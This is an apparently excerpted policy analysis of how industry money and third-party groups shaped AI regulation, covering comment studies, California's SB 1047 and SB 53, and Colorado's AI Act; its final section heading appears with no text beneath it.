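In 2014, Florida Power & Light pressed state regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy efficiency goals. Its donations to the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, doubled that year, and the branch filed comments that repeated the company's lobbying material word for word. The regulators cited those comments when they cut the efficiency goals by 90%. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. In Cleveland, a church leader voiced concerns about a power company's plan, then became the lead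 signatory of a letter supporting the plan around the time the company's foundation gave his church $100,000.

The Mobil Foundation's leaked budget for 1994 suggests that companies may fund researchers whose findings already suit them, rather than use grants to change those findings. The budget gives a reason for each grant, usually under the heading "Benefits to Mobil". It recommends $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda because one scientist's findings were generally supportive of the oil industry and could influence regulation in Mobil's favour.

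Journalists, lawyers and campaigners revealed these cases because they looked suspicious, so the cases don't show how common each kind is. But even if every grantee is sincere, an agency that doesn't know about the grants will take the extra comments as a sign of broader support than the company has. Bertrand and colleagues think disclosure could reduce the problem.

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount would be 2.5 times what companies gave through their political action committees and 35% of what they spent on federal lobbying. Companies gave more in a district when its member of Congress sat on committees that mattered to the company, and their campaign donations followed a similar pattern.

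*Hall of Mirrors* gives a broader figure of about $251 million a year for all grants to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as their donors. Many of those grants surely had no political purpose. But both studies cover only grants from corporate foundations, and a company that wanted to hide its support could give the money directly.

The researchers also did not measure how long any rule took. Their comparison of comments with final rules leaves out proposals that agencies shelved, such as the menthol ban, where paid opposition might have caused the longest delays.

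### Comments on AI

To study comments on AI policy, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for terms such as "large language model" and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the folder in which an agency collects the documents and comments on one subject. The 40 dockets had drawn 13,698 comments, and 2,664 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, attachments and anything shorter than two pages.

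The researchers wanted to know who gives regulators evidence, so they had a language model copy out each sentence in the comments that cited a source, along with the source. They checked its work against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type, and about four-fifths of what it returned was correct. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites. The table compares each group's citations with those in company comments of the same length.

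| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (could be chance) | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (could be chance) |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 (could be chance) |

Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than other people's, but they should have contained more if companies captured regulators by supplying most of that evidence. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture, though companies can still use lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Tran and colleagues also point out that the scarcity of evidence conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. Trade associations cited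 far more law than companies did, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

About half of the companies' comments cited the company's own work, but other groups also cited their own. Thirty-eight commenters, the top 5%, made 55% of all self-citations. They included 13 civil society organisations and ten companies. Any risk from commenters supplying their own evidence seems to lie more with particular organisations than with industry as a whole.

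Many of the 40 dockets, perhaps most, may not have been for proposed rules. Tran and colleagues included requests for information, in which an agency asks for views without proposing anything, but do not say how many. They selected dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, and note that many have produced no regulation. A request for information doesn't oblige the agency to write a rule or answer every objection, so there may be no rule to delay, and companies have less reason to put effort into their comments.

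The researchers also did not trace commenters' funding. They classified commenters by type of organisation, so a university centre with a company grant counts as a university, and an advocacy group with a company grant counts as civil society. If AI companies fund nonprofits in the way *Hall of Mirrors* describes, some of the evidence in those categories came from groups with industry money. The study rules out the simplest form of information capture in these dockets, but it provides little evidence about industry-funded third parties.

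### Volume, attention and changes to rules

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argued that companies can gain control of a rule through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter this information. Participants may later need to show a court that they raised a point, so it is safer for them to submit too much than too little. Agencies and poorer participants then struggle to keep up.

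Tran and colleagues' results do not settle whether companies overwhelm agencies with material on AI rules, because the study compared comments of equal length. A company can cite little per page and still overwhelm an agency by sending many more pages. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which well-resourced groups sent massive comments that seemed designed to fill the record for a later lawsuit.

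Holm and Goodwin describe research that found little new information in comments from form-letter campaigns, like the one against the menthol ban. Tran and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Balla and colleagues, which found that mass campaigns have had little measurable influence on final rules. The lack of new information may explain this.

Researchers disagree about how much comments matter. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, while later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that they did. Wagner (2025) concluded that deliberations during rulemaking influence rules, but that agencies vary considerably. According to the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests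 for substantive changes succeeded much less often. Well-argued comments seem to have more influence. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found that the US financial markets regulator responded more to well-argued comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members.

Love found that most agency citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, so a citation may not mean that the comment influenced the rule. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. According to Tran and colleagues, Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge such comments to protect the rule in court while keeping their own policy. Some of the extra attention that Bertrand and colleagues measured could therefore be careful rebuttal. Still, about a third of the citations did accompany a change, and a company may need to change only one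 clause.

Even a comment that the agency rejects can delay a rule. The Mercatus study found that agencies wrote much more detailed replies to legal objections than to others, but rarely changed policy because of them. A funder who wanted to slow a rule would therefore do best to pay for new legal and technical objections. A grantee who only repeats the donor's argument can still make the opposition look broader, which might lead a cautious official to postpone the rule. None of these studies measured how long either effect delays a rule.

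State legislatures, which have passed the main US laws on frontier AI, have no comparable duty to answer comments. Breadth of support may matter more there, judging by political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz's study of Congress. He examined the positions of 13,000 organisations on 4,700 bills, Chicago Booth reports. For each bill, he counted the types of interest in favour, such as industries, unions and social groups, and subtracted the number of types against. A bill whose score rose from below average to above average was 9 percentage points more likely to get committee consideration. The number of groups and the money spent on lobbying mattered less. Lorenz did not look at who funded the groups, but his result suggests that a company opposing a bill would gain more from one unlikely ally than from several more companies like itself.

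## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, in February 2024. The legislature amended it in response to many of the objections it drew, though it had no duty to answer them, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. Comparing the two texts shows which of the duties that opponents attacked in 2024 became law.

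### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Another company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on additional data, also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

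Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests for dangerous capabilities. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

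The bill also required cloud companies to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to ask whether the customer meant to do so. The requirement applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

Few developers would have had to comply with SB 1047. Meta released Llama 3.1 two months before the veto and reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version, less than two-fifths of the bill's threshold. Perhaps half a dozen companies could afford to train a much larger model, which is close to Brookings' estimate of how many companies SB 53 covers.

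### The opponents and their money

Developers disagreed about SB 1047. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Google and Meta also objected in their own names. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them in August, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill.

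| Type | Prominent opponents | Known financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Would have had to comply with the bill |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Owns shares in AI companies |
| Start-up groups | Y Combinator, with more than a hundred start-ups | Owns shares in the start-ups it trains |
| Trade associations | California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Money from member or partner companies, including large technology firms |
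| Academics | Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng of Stanford; researchers at several California universities | Li co-founded the AI company World Labs, in which Andreessen Horowitz invested. Ng runs a venture fund and sits on Amazon's board. Many of the others had no known stake |
| Members of Congress | Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats; Nancy Pelosi | Campaign donations from the technology industry, but no known payment for opposing the bill |

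Only some of these opponents were industry-funded third parties. OpenAI spoke for itself, and Andreessen Horowitz was protecting its own investments. The trade associations qualify, but they were widely known in Sacramento to represent companies, so their opposition was not manufactured.

The academics are harder to classify. Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would harm university research and open models. She had a stake in the industry, but she had campaigned for public access to computing power for years before she founded World Labs, so her stake probably did not create her position. World Labs was also far smaller than the companies the bill targeted.

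Some academics did not disclose such ties when they wrote about AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article in which 17 researchers argued that highly committal AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17, including Li and a Meta vice president, had company affiliations that the article did not mention. The researchers later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. The article was not about SB 1047, so it is evidence of poor disclosure in the wider debate and not of a paid campaign against the bill.

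Supporters also had financial ties. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. That foundation was financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI models for safety. Critics pointed out that the company might profit from mandatory audits, and he said in July 2024 that he was giving up his shares. Like Li, he had held his views before co-founding his company.

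### Prison, start-ups and open models

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both warned that the bill could send developers to prison. Early versions required a developer to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury, so a person who deliberately lied to the state could have faced prosecution. But they did not make it a crime to build a model that somebody else misused, as Wiener explained in an open letter in July 2024. The legislature deleted the perjury clause in August. The final text still required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, but the attorney general could enforce the act only through civil lawsuits, so the warning, which had been misleading in June, was wrong by the time Newsom received the bill.

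The claim that SB 1047 would burden start-ups was more reasonable in February than in August. Wiener's first draft also covered any model that performed about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little it cost to train. As training became more efficient, that clause could have applied to small companies. The legislature dropped it and added the $100 million minimum, then the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Under the amended bill, a start-up could spend $9 million adapting somebody else's model without counting as a developer.

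Opponents also said the bill would end the publication of model weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone can download and run once they are published. They cited the shutdown requirement, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The shutdown requirement in the final text covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so this objection no longer applied.

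A second objection about open models was sounder. The safety plan had to account for modifications by other people, and the ban on release applied if a modified copy posed an unreasonable risk. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. Meta could therefore have found it difficult to publish a very capable model lawfully, while a company that kept its weights private would have had less to prove. Start-ups and universities that relied on Meta's models would have been harmed indirectly if Meta had stopped publishing them. Nobody had shown that it would stop, but the worry was reasonable, and people could hold it without being funded by industry.

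### From committee to veto

SB 1047 went through the legislature quickly, in 204 days. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* lists six committee approvals between 4 April and 15 August 2024. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate gave final approval 30–9 the next day, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The session ended on 31 August, so Wiener had more reason to settle objections by amending the bill than to let them continue.

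Opponents therefore won concessions in the legislature but delayed the bill little, if at all. The August amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties for carelessness before any harm had occurred or was imminent. Wiener had planned a new state office to supervise developers. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* reports that he settled for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency.

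Congress had no formal role in the bill, but in mid-August Lofgren and seven other members asked Governor Newsom to veto it if it passed. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Pelosi published her own criticism a day later. Lofgren and Pelosi were senior California Democrats, like Newsom, which probably gave their objections more weight than a company's.

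Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous or more so, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but wanted any rule to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

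Opponents had made several of these arguments before Newsom did. The trade associations had argued that small companies could build risky models, and the Lofgren letter had also demanded better evidence. Newsom could have reached the same conclusions himself, but the overlap is close enough that the objections probably had some influence.

The argument about small models is odd coming from opponents who also said the bill would hurt start-ups, because regulating small models would bring more start-ups under the law. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that the governor, in his veto message, faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

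Newsom's signing of SB 53 suggests that he objected more to SB 1047's ban on release and legal liability than to its compute threshold. SB 53 uses the same threshold and does even less about small developers, because it reserves its heaviest duties for large companies. He could also have believed what he wrote in 2024 and still signed SB 53, because a transparency law does less damage if it covers the wrong models.

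### The working group and the second bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state write better rules. The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Li; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

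A public opponent of SB 1047 with her own AI company thus helped to write the advice on its replacement. The group's final report in June 2025 nevertheless favoured publishing safety information, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders evaluate models. It would probably have recommended voluntary measures if industry money had decided the result. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the second bill, quotes a passage in which the group used the example of the tobacco industry to argue for openness about companies' internal research on risk.

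Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May, when it contained little beyond whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. He added the duties on safety plans and incident reports after the group published its report. The Assembly's privacy committee then added annual outside audits, which would start in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

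Amendments removed the audits from the bill in early September 2025, a week before the final votes. The Assembly committee lists this among more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Developers would have to report most incidents only if they caused actual harm. The amended bill also barred cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, a narrower form of the preemption that tobacco companies had sought from state legislatures.

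Paid third parties were prominent in that opposition. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They did not get everything they wanted. Their joint letter asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, and for a law based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They could quote the working group in support of the second request, since it had warned against thresholds based on a company's size.

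Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote to the committee that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It added that a common legal standard would make it harder for competitors to gain an advantage by cutting back on safety. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate approved the final text 29–8 on 13 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

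### The two texts compared

| Duty | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if the developer also has over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Written before training; must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Published; must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk |
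| Before release | Assess the risk; no release if it is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from January 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Internal use | Same assessment and safeguards as for release | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months |
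| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for repeat violations, but only for harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the thresholds | A state agency, with the board's approval | The legislature, on a state department's advice |

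SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent certain outcomes, while SB 53 mostly requires them to explain what they are doing. A company that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it probably complies with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that the plan itself was inadequate.

In serious cases, SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53. A covered model cost at least $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been at least $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. For a model that cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat violation.

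SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 on a few points. The state can fine a large developer for failing to publish its plan. Under SB 1047, the main remedy would have been a court order, unless the failure caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also has no minimum training cost. When it becomes possible to train a 10^26 model for $50 million, the developer will still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, which SB 1047 would not have covered. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That rule addresses the tobacco companies' main fault, deception, more directly than a safety test would.

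### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the legislature was completing SB 53, OpenAI sent legal demands to nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, among other things, and was using a separate lawsuit to intimidate its critics. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, another supporter of the bill, for information about its funding and its contacts with journalists and officials. NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits had received such demands.

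The lawsuit was Elon Musk's case against OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to align it with other rules. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

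OpenAI's question about funding was fair. Musk owned a competing developer, so a nonprofit that took his money to campaign against OpenAI would have been an industry-funded third party. But OpenAI did not need Calvin's correspondence about a state bill to find out whether Musk had paid Encode. Contesting such a demand may also take a large part of a small organisation's budget. The subpoenas did not slow SB 53, which passed within weeks, and the recipients continued to criticise OpenAI. Such subpoenas might still discourage other small groups from supporting a bill that a large developer dislikes, though it would be hard to measure how many stay silent for that reason.

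### How much delay the opposition caused

SB 1047's main duties would have started on 1 January 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) records that the legislature did not classify the bill as urgent, and an ordinary California law signed in September takes effect the following 1 January. SB 53's duties started on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so the delay was 12 months.

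Some duties were delayed by more than a year and others by less. SB 1047's large fines would have applied only to harm from January 2026 onwards, so developers faced their first possible fines at about the same time under either bill. SB 1047 would also have required audits from January 2026, and California now has no date for them. Illinois' audits, the first any state has required for frontier models, will start two years after SB 1047's would have. The one-year delay affected few models, since CSIS could find only three above the threshold as late as May 2026.

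The veto caused the 12-month delay, and Newsom had reasons for it that were independent of anyone's campaign. He began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the state relies heavily on income tax from people who work in technology. Many people also expected him to run for president. He was willing to regulate AI in some cases, having signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. Those bills dealt with narrower and better-established harms, such as deepfakes, so signing them was at least consistent with his demand for evidence.

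Newsom would have heard sincere opposition to SB 1047 even without industry lobbying. Twelve days before vetoing the bill, he told a conference in San Francisco that he feared a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. Researchers who used open models had made that argument publicly for months, many of them without any known payment. Andreessen Horowitz and the trade associations amplified an argument they had not invented.

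The bill also had drafting faults. One clause defined a modified copy of a covered model partly by fine-tuning that used less than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the clause seems to exclude copies fine-tuned for less, although cheap fine-tuning is the usual way to remove a model's safeguards. A careful governor could have wanted a second draft for reasons like this. Anthropic thought prescriptive technical mandates had "plagued" the first bill.

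Many people consider SB 53 the better law because developers can comply with it and it gives the state information it can use to write stricter rules later. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. If SB 53 is the better law, some of the 12-month delay produced an improvement. The case for SB 53 explains why Wiener moved from liability to transparency, but it does not explain why the bill lost its audits. The audits followed the working group's advice, and the opposition had them removed.

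If Newsom would have signed SB 1047 without the paid opposition, the industry's money caused the full 12-month delay; otherwise it caused none. A veto was quite likely anyway, given his own reasons and the unpaid criticism he heard, so the expected delay from the money is probably well under a year. Paid groups more clearly helped weaken SB 53, because trade associations made up most of the registered opposition and the Assembly committee attributed the September cuts to opponents' concerns.

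## Colorado's AI Act: a law with many regulated businesses

Both of Wiener's bills placed their main duties on a handful of AI developers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have reached thousands of businesses, because it applied to anyone who used an AI system to help decide whom to hire, lend to or house. Its duties depended on what people used a system for rather than how capable it was, so it was not a frontier AI law. It is a useful contrast because so many organisations faced costs of their own and had a reason to object whether or not anybody paid them.

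### What the Act required

The Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in making one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists eight fields for such decisions: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

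Developers of such systems and deployers, the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's training data, limitations and testing. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell people before using it to make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give that person the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and usually an appeal to a human. Developers and deployers who discovered that a system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

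A property company with 60 employees that bought a tenant-screening tool would have had all of a deployer's duties, even though it hadn't built the tool. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

There seems to be no official count of the businesses the Act would have covered, but the exemption for small deployers is a starting point for an estimate. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped the risk programme and the impact assessment if it used the system as the developer intended and did not train it on its own data. It would still have had to give people notices and a way to appeal.

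Colorado has roughly 150,000 businesses with employees, and perhaps 10,000 of them have 50 or more. If between 10% and 50% of these larger businesses used AI in a covered decision, 1,000 to 5,000 of them would have had the full duties. If 2% to 10% of the smaller ones did, another 2,800 to 14,000 would have had the lighter duties. These percentages are guesses. The totals leave out public bodies and most developers, and they aren't adjusted for a clause that treated insurers and some banks as compliant if they already followed comparable rules. But even the low total of 3,800 is several hundred times Brookings' estimate for SB 53.

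### From signature to replacement

| Date | Event | Start of the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the Act | 1 February 2026 |
| 5 May 2025 | A Senate committee shelves a bill to amend it | Unchanged |
| 6 May 2025 | House Democrats fail to add a delay to an unrelated bill | Unchanged |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signs a postponement after a special session | 30 June 2026 |
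| April 2026 | The developer xAI sues, and a federal court blocks enforcement | Unchanged, but without enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a replacement | 1 January 2027 |

Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills for both states. Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, so Colorado would have to act alone. Governor Jared Polis, an internet entrepreneur in the 1990s, signed Colorado's bill "with reservations". The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that his administration had wanted a task force instead of a law. In his signing letter, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for improvements before the Act took effect.

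A week later, 16 organisations wrote to thank Polis for his concerns. In their letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), they asked for a task force and changes to the text. They also argued that discrimination law already protected people, and that a late start date would not by itself reduce the risk to businesses. Many of them had lobbied the legislature in April, so they may have influenced Polis before he signed. But he had expressed his doubts publicly before they sent this letter.

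The task force agreed on little. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the president of the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, pleaded for a later start at the committee hearing in May 2025. The same day, Polis and other officials asked the legislature to delay the Act until January 2027, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Legislature Fails to Delay Implementation of AI Law*. Rodriguez reportedly killed his own amending bill, and Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the Act, stopped the last attempt to delay it with a filibuster.

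Polis called a special session that August, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI Act on its agenda. In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon cites an Axios Denver count of more than 100 companies and organisations that hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's new bill. By Sunday 24 August, consumer groups, some technology companies and others had a tentative deal. Rodriguez had dropped one of the most disputed disclosure duties and offered a three-month delay.

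The deal collapsed the next day over joint and several liability, which generally lets an injured person recover the full damages from any one of the parties responsible. The clause would have covered both developers and deployers. Rodriguez had removed some exceptions to it during the debate, and he withdrew the clause itself too late to save the deal. He then deleted the rest of the bill and delayed the Act's start date by five months. National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025) adds that the House voted for October 2026 before accepting June.

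xAI sued in its own name in April 2026, so its role was open. The US Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws, also went to court. It objected to a provision on diversity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). This was presumably the clause that let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants without counting it as discrimination.

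*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the court order blocking enforcement to 27 April. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (Jones Walker, 2026) reports that both sides had requested the suspension, so it was not a judgment against the Act. The legislature rewrote the Act before any court ruled on the suits. Polis had been urging a rewrite for two years, so the litigation was hardly the main cause. It may still have weakened the Act's defenders, who could no longer threaten to let the old text take effect in June.

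### Eleven months and four duties

The surviving duties will start in January 2027, 11 months late. The special session added five months, three of which Rodriguez had already offered, and the replacement law added six. Polis and the other officials had requested the January 2027 date in May 2025. The attorney general may not be able to enforce the new law from that date, because the court's order bars him from starting enforcement for now.

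| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Annual impact assessment | Deployers | None |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
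| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes, with the main reasons | Within 30 days, with a description of the system's role |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the system |
| Small deployers | Exempt from the costliest duties | No exemption |

The first four rows show dilution. Nobody will ever have to comply with those duties, so counting only the 11-month delay would understate what opponents won. The original act also covered legal services, but National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* does not list them among the fields the new law covers.

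PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) defends the replacement law for focusing on outcomes instead of technology. That is a little unfair to the 2024 Act, which also applied only to systems used in important decisions. The new law's more detailed requirements for human review are a better argument for it. A rejected tenant may gain more from a trained reviewer who can overrule the system than from a risk assessment the tenant never sees. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law sets out how to divide the blame between developers and deployers when someone sues. It also removes a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and corrected their own violations. Rodriguez himself sponsored the new law, which had broad support from both parties.

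The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objects that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. EPIC has a good point, especially about discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 30% of applicants under 50 and 20% of equally qualified older applicants. Under the new law, each rejected applicant can learn that the employer used a tool and ask a person to review the decision, but can't detect the pattern from a single rejection. The 2024 Act would have required the employer to check for this pattern every year.

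That safeguard was imperfect too. The employer could have done its own assessment badly, and the Act exempted assessments given to the attorney general from public records requests. Much would have depended on how often the attorney general asked to see them. Losing the assessments still matters, because individual complaints are a poor way to find differences between groups.

### Who wanted changes or more time

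Colorado requires lobbyists to register their clients and positions. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) reproduces the entries for Rodriguez's failed May 2025 bill to amend the act, which name about 95 clients. Roughly half wanted to amend the bill, and two in five were only monitoring it. About a fifth of the clients were technology or telecoms companies or their trade groups. Google, Amazon and IBM registered in their own names, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI did not.

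| Group | What it is known to have done | Own costs under the 2024 Act | Technology company money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies, such as Google and Salesforce | Sought amendments | Yes, as developers and employers | Their own |
| Technology trade groups, such as the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress | Sought changes to the Act; the Colorado group also asked for delay | Small, apart from their members' costs | Yes, from members or partners |
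| Chambers of commerce | Sought amendments; the Colorado Chamber welcomed the delay | Mostly their members' costs | Probably some, but the amount is not public |
| Hospitals and doctors | Sought amendments; the Colorado Hospital Association also signed the 2024 letter | Yes, for tools used in care or hiring | None known |
| Schools and universities | Sought amendments | Yes, for admissions and hiring | None known |
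| Counties and towns | Mostly monitored the bill | Yes, according to Polis | None known |
| Start-up and local AI groups, such as the Colorado Independent AI Coalition | Sought amendments or signed the 2024 letter | Probably, for some members | Unknown |

The register is limited as evidence about delay. It lists positions on a bill that would have changed the Act, so a hospital or school listed as "amending" did not necessarily want a later start date. Groups could also oppose the bill for opposite reasons. Its opponents included both the Colorado Technology Association and an association of lawyers who represent employees. The register also does not show who funded each client. This matters most for the local AI groups, where manufactured opposition would be easiest to miss, though nobody has shown that any of the opposition was manufactured.

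Counts of lobbyists can also exaggerate the effort behind a position. Bent County, a rural county that was only monitoring the bill, has eight entries, probably because lobbying firms list their staff individually.

Opponents of delay also had organised help. IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* describes a joint brief in which the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, a labour federation and the legal nonprofit Towards Justice argued that delay would hurt consumers and workers. They also accused "Big Tech and venture capital groups" of changing their demands during the negotiations.

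### Whether anyone needed to manufacture opposition

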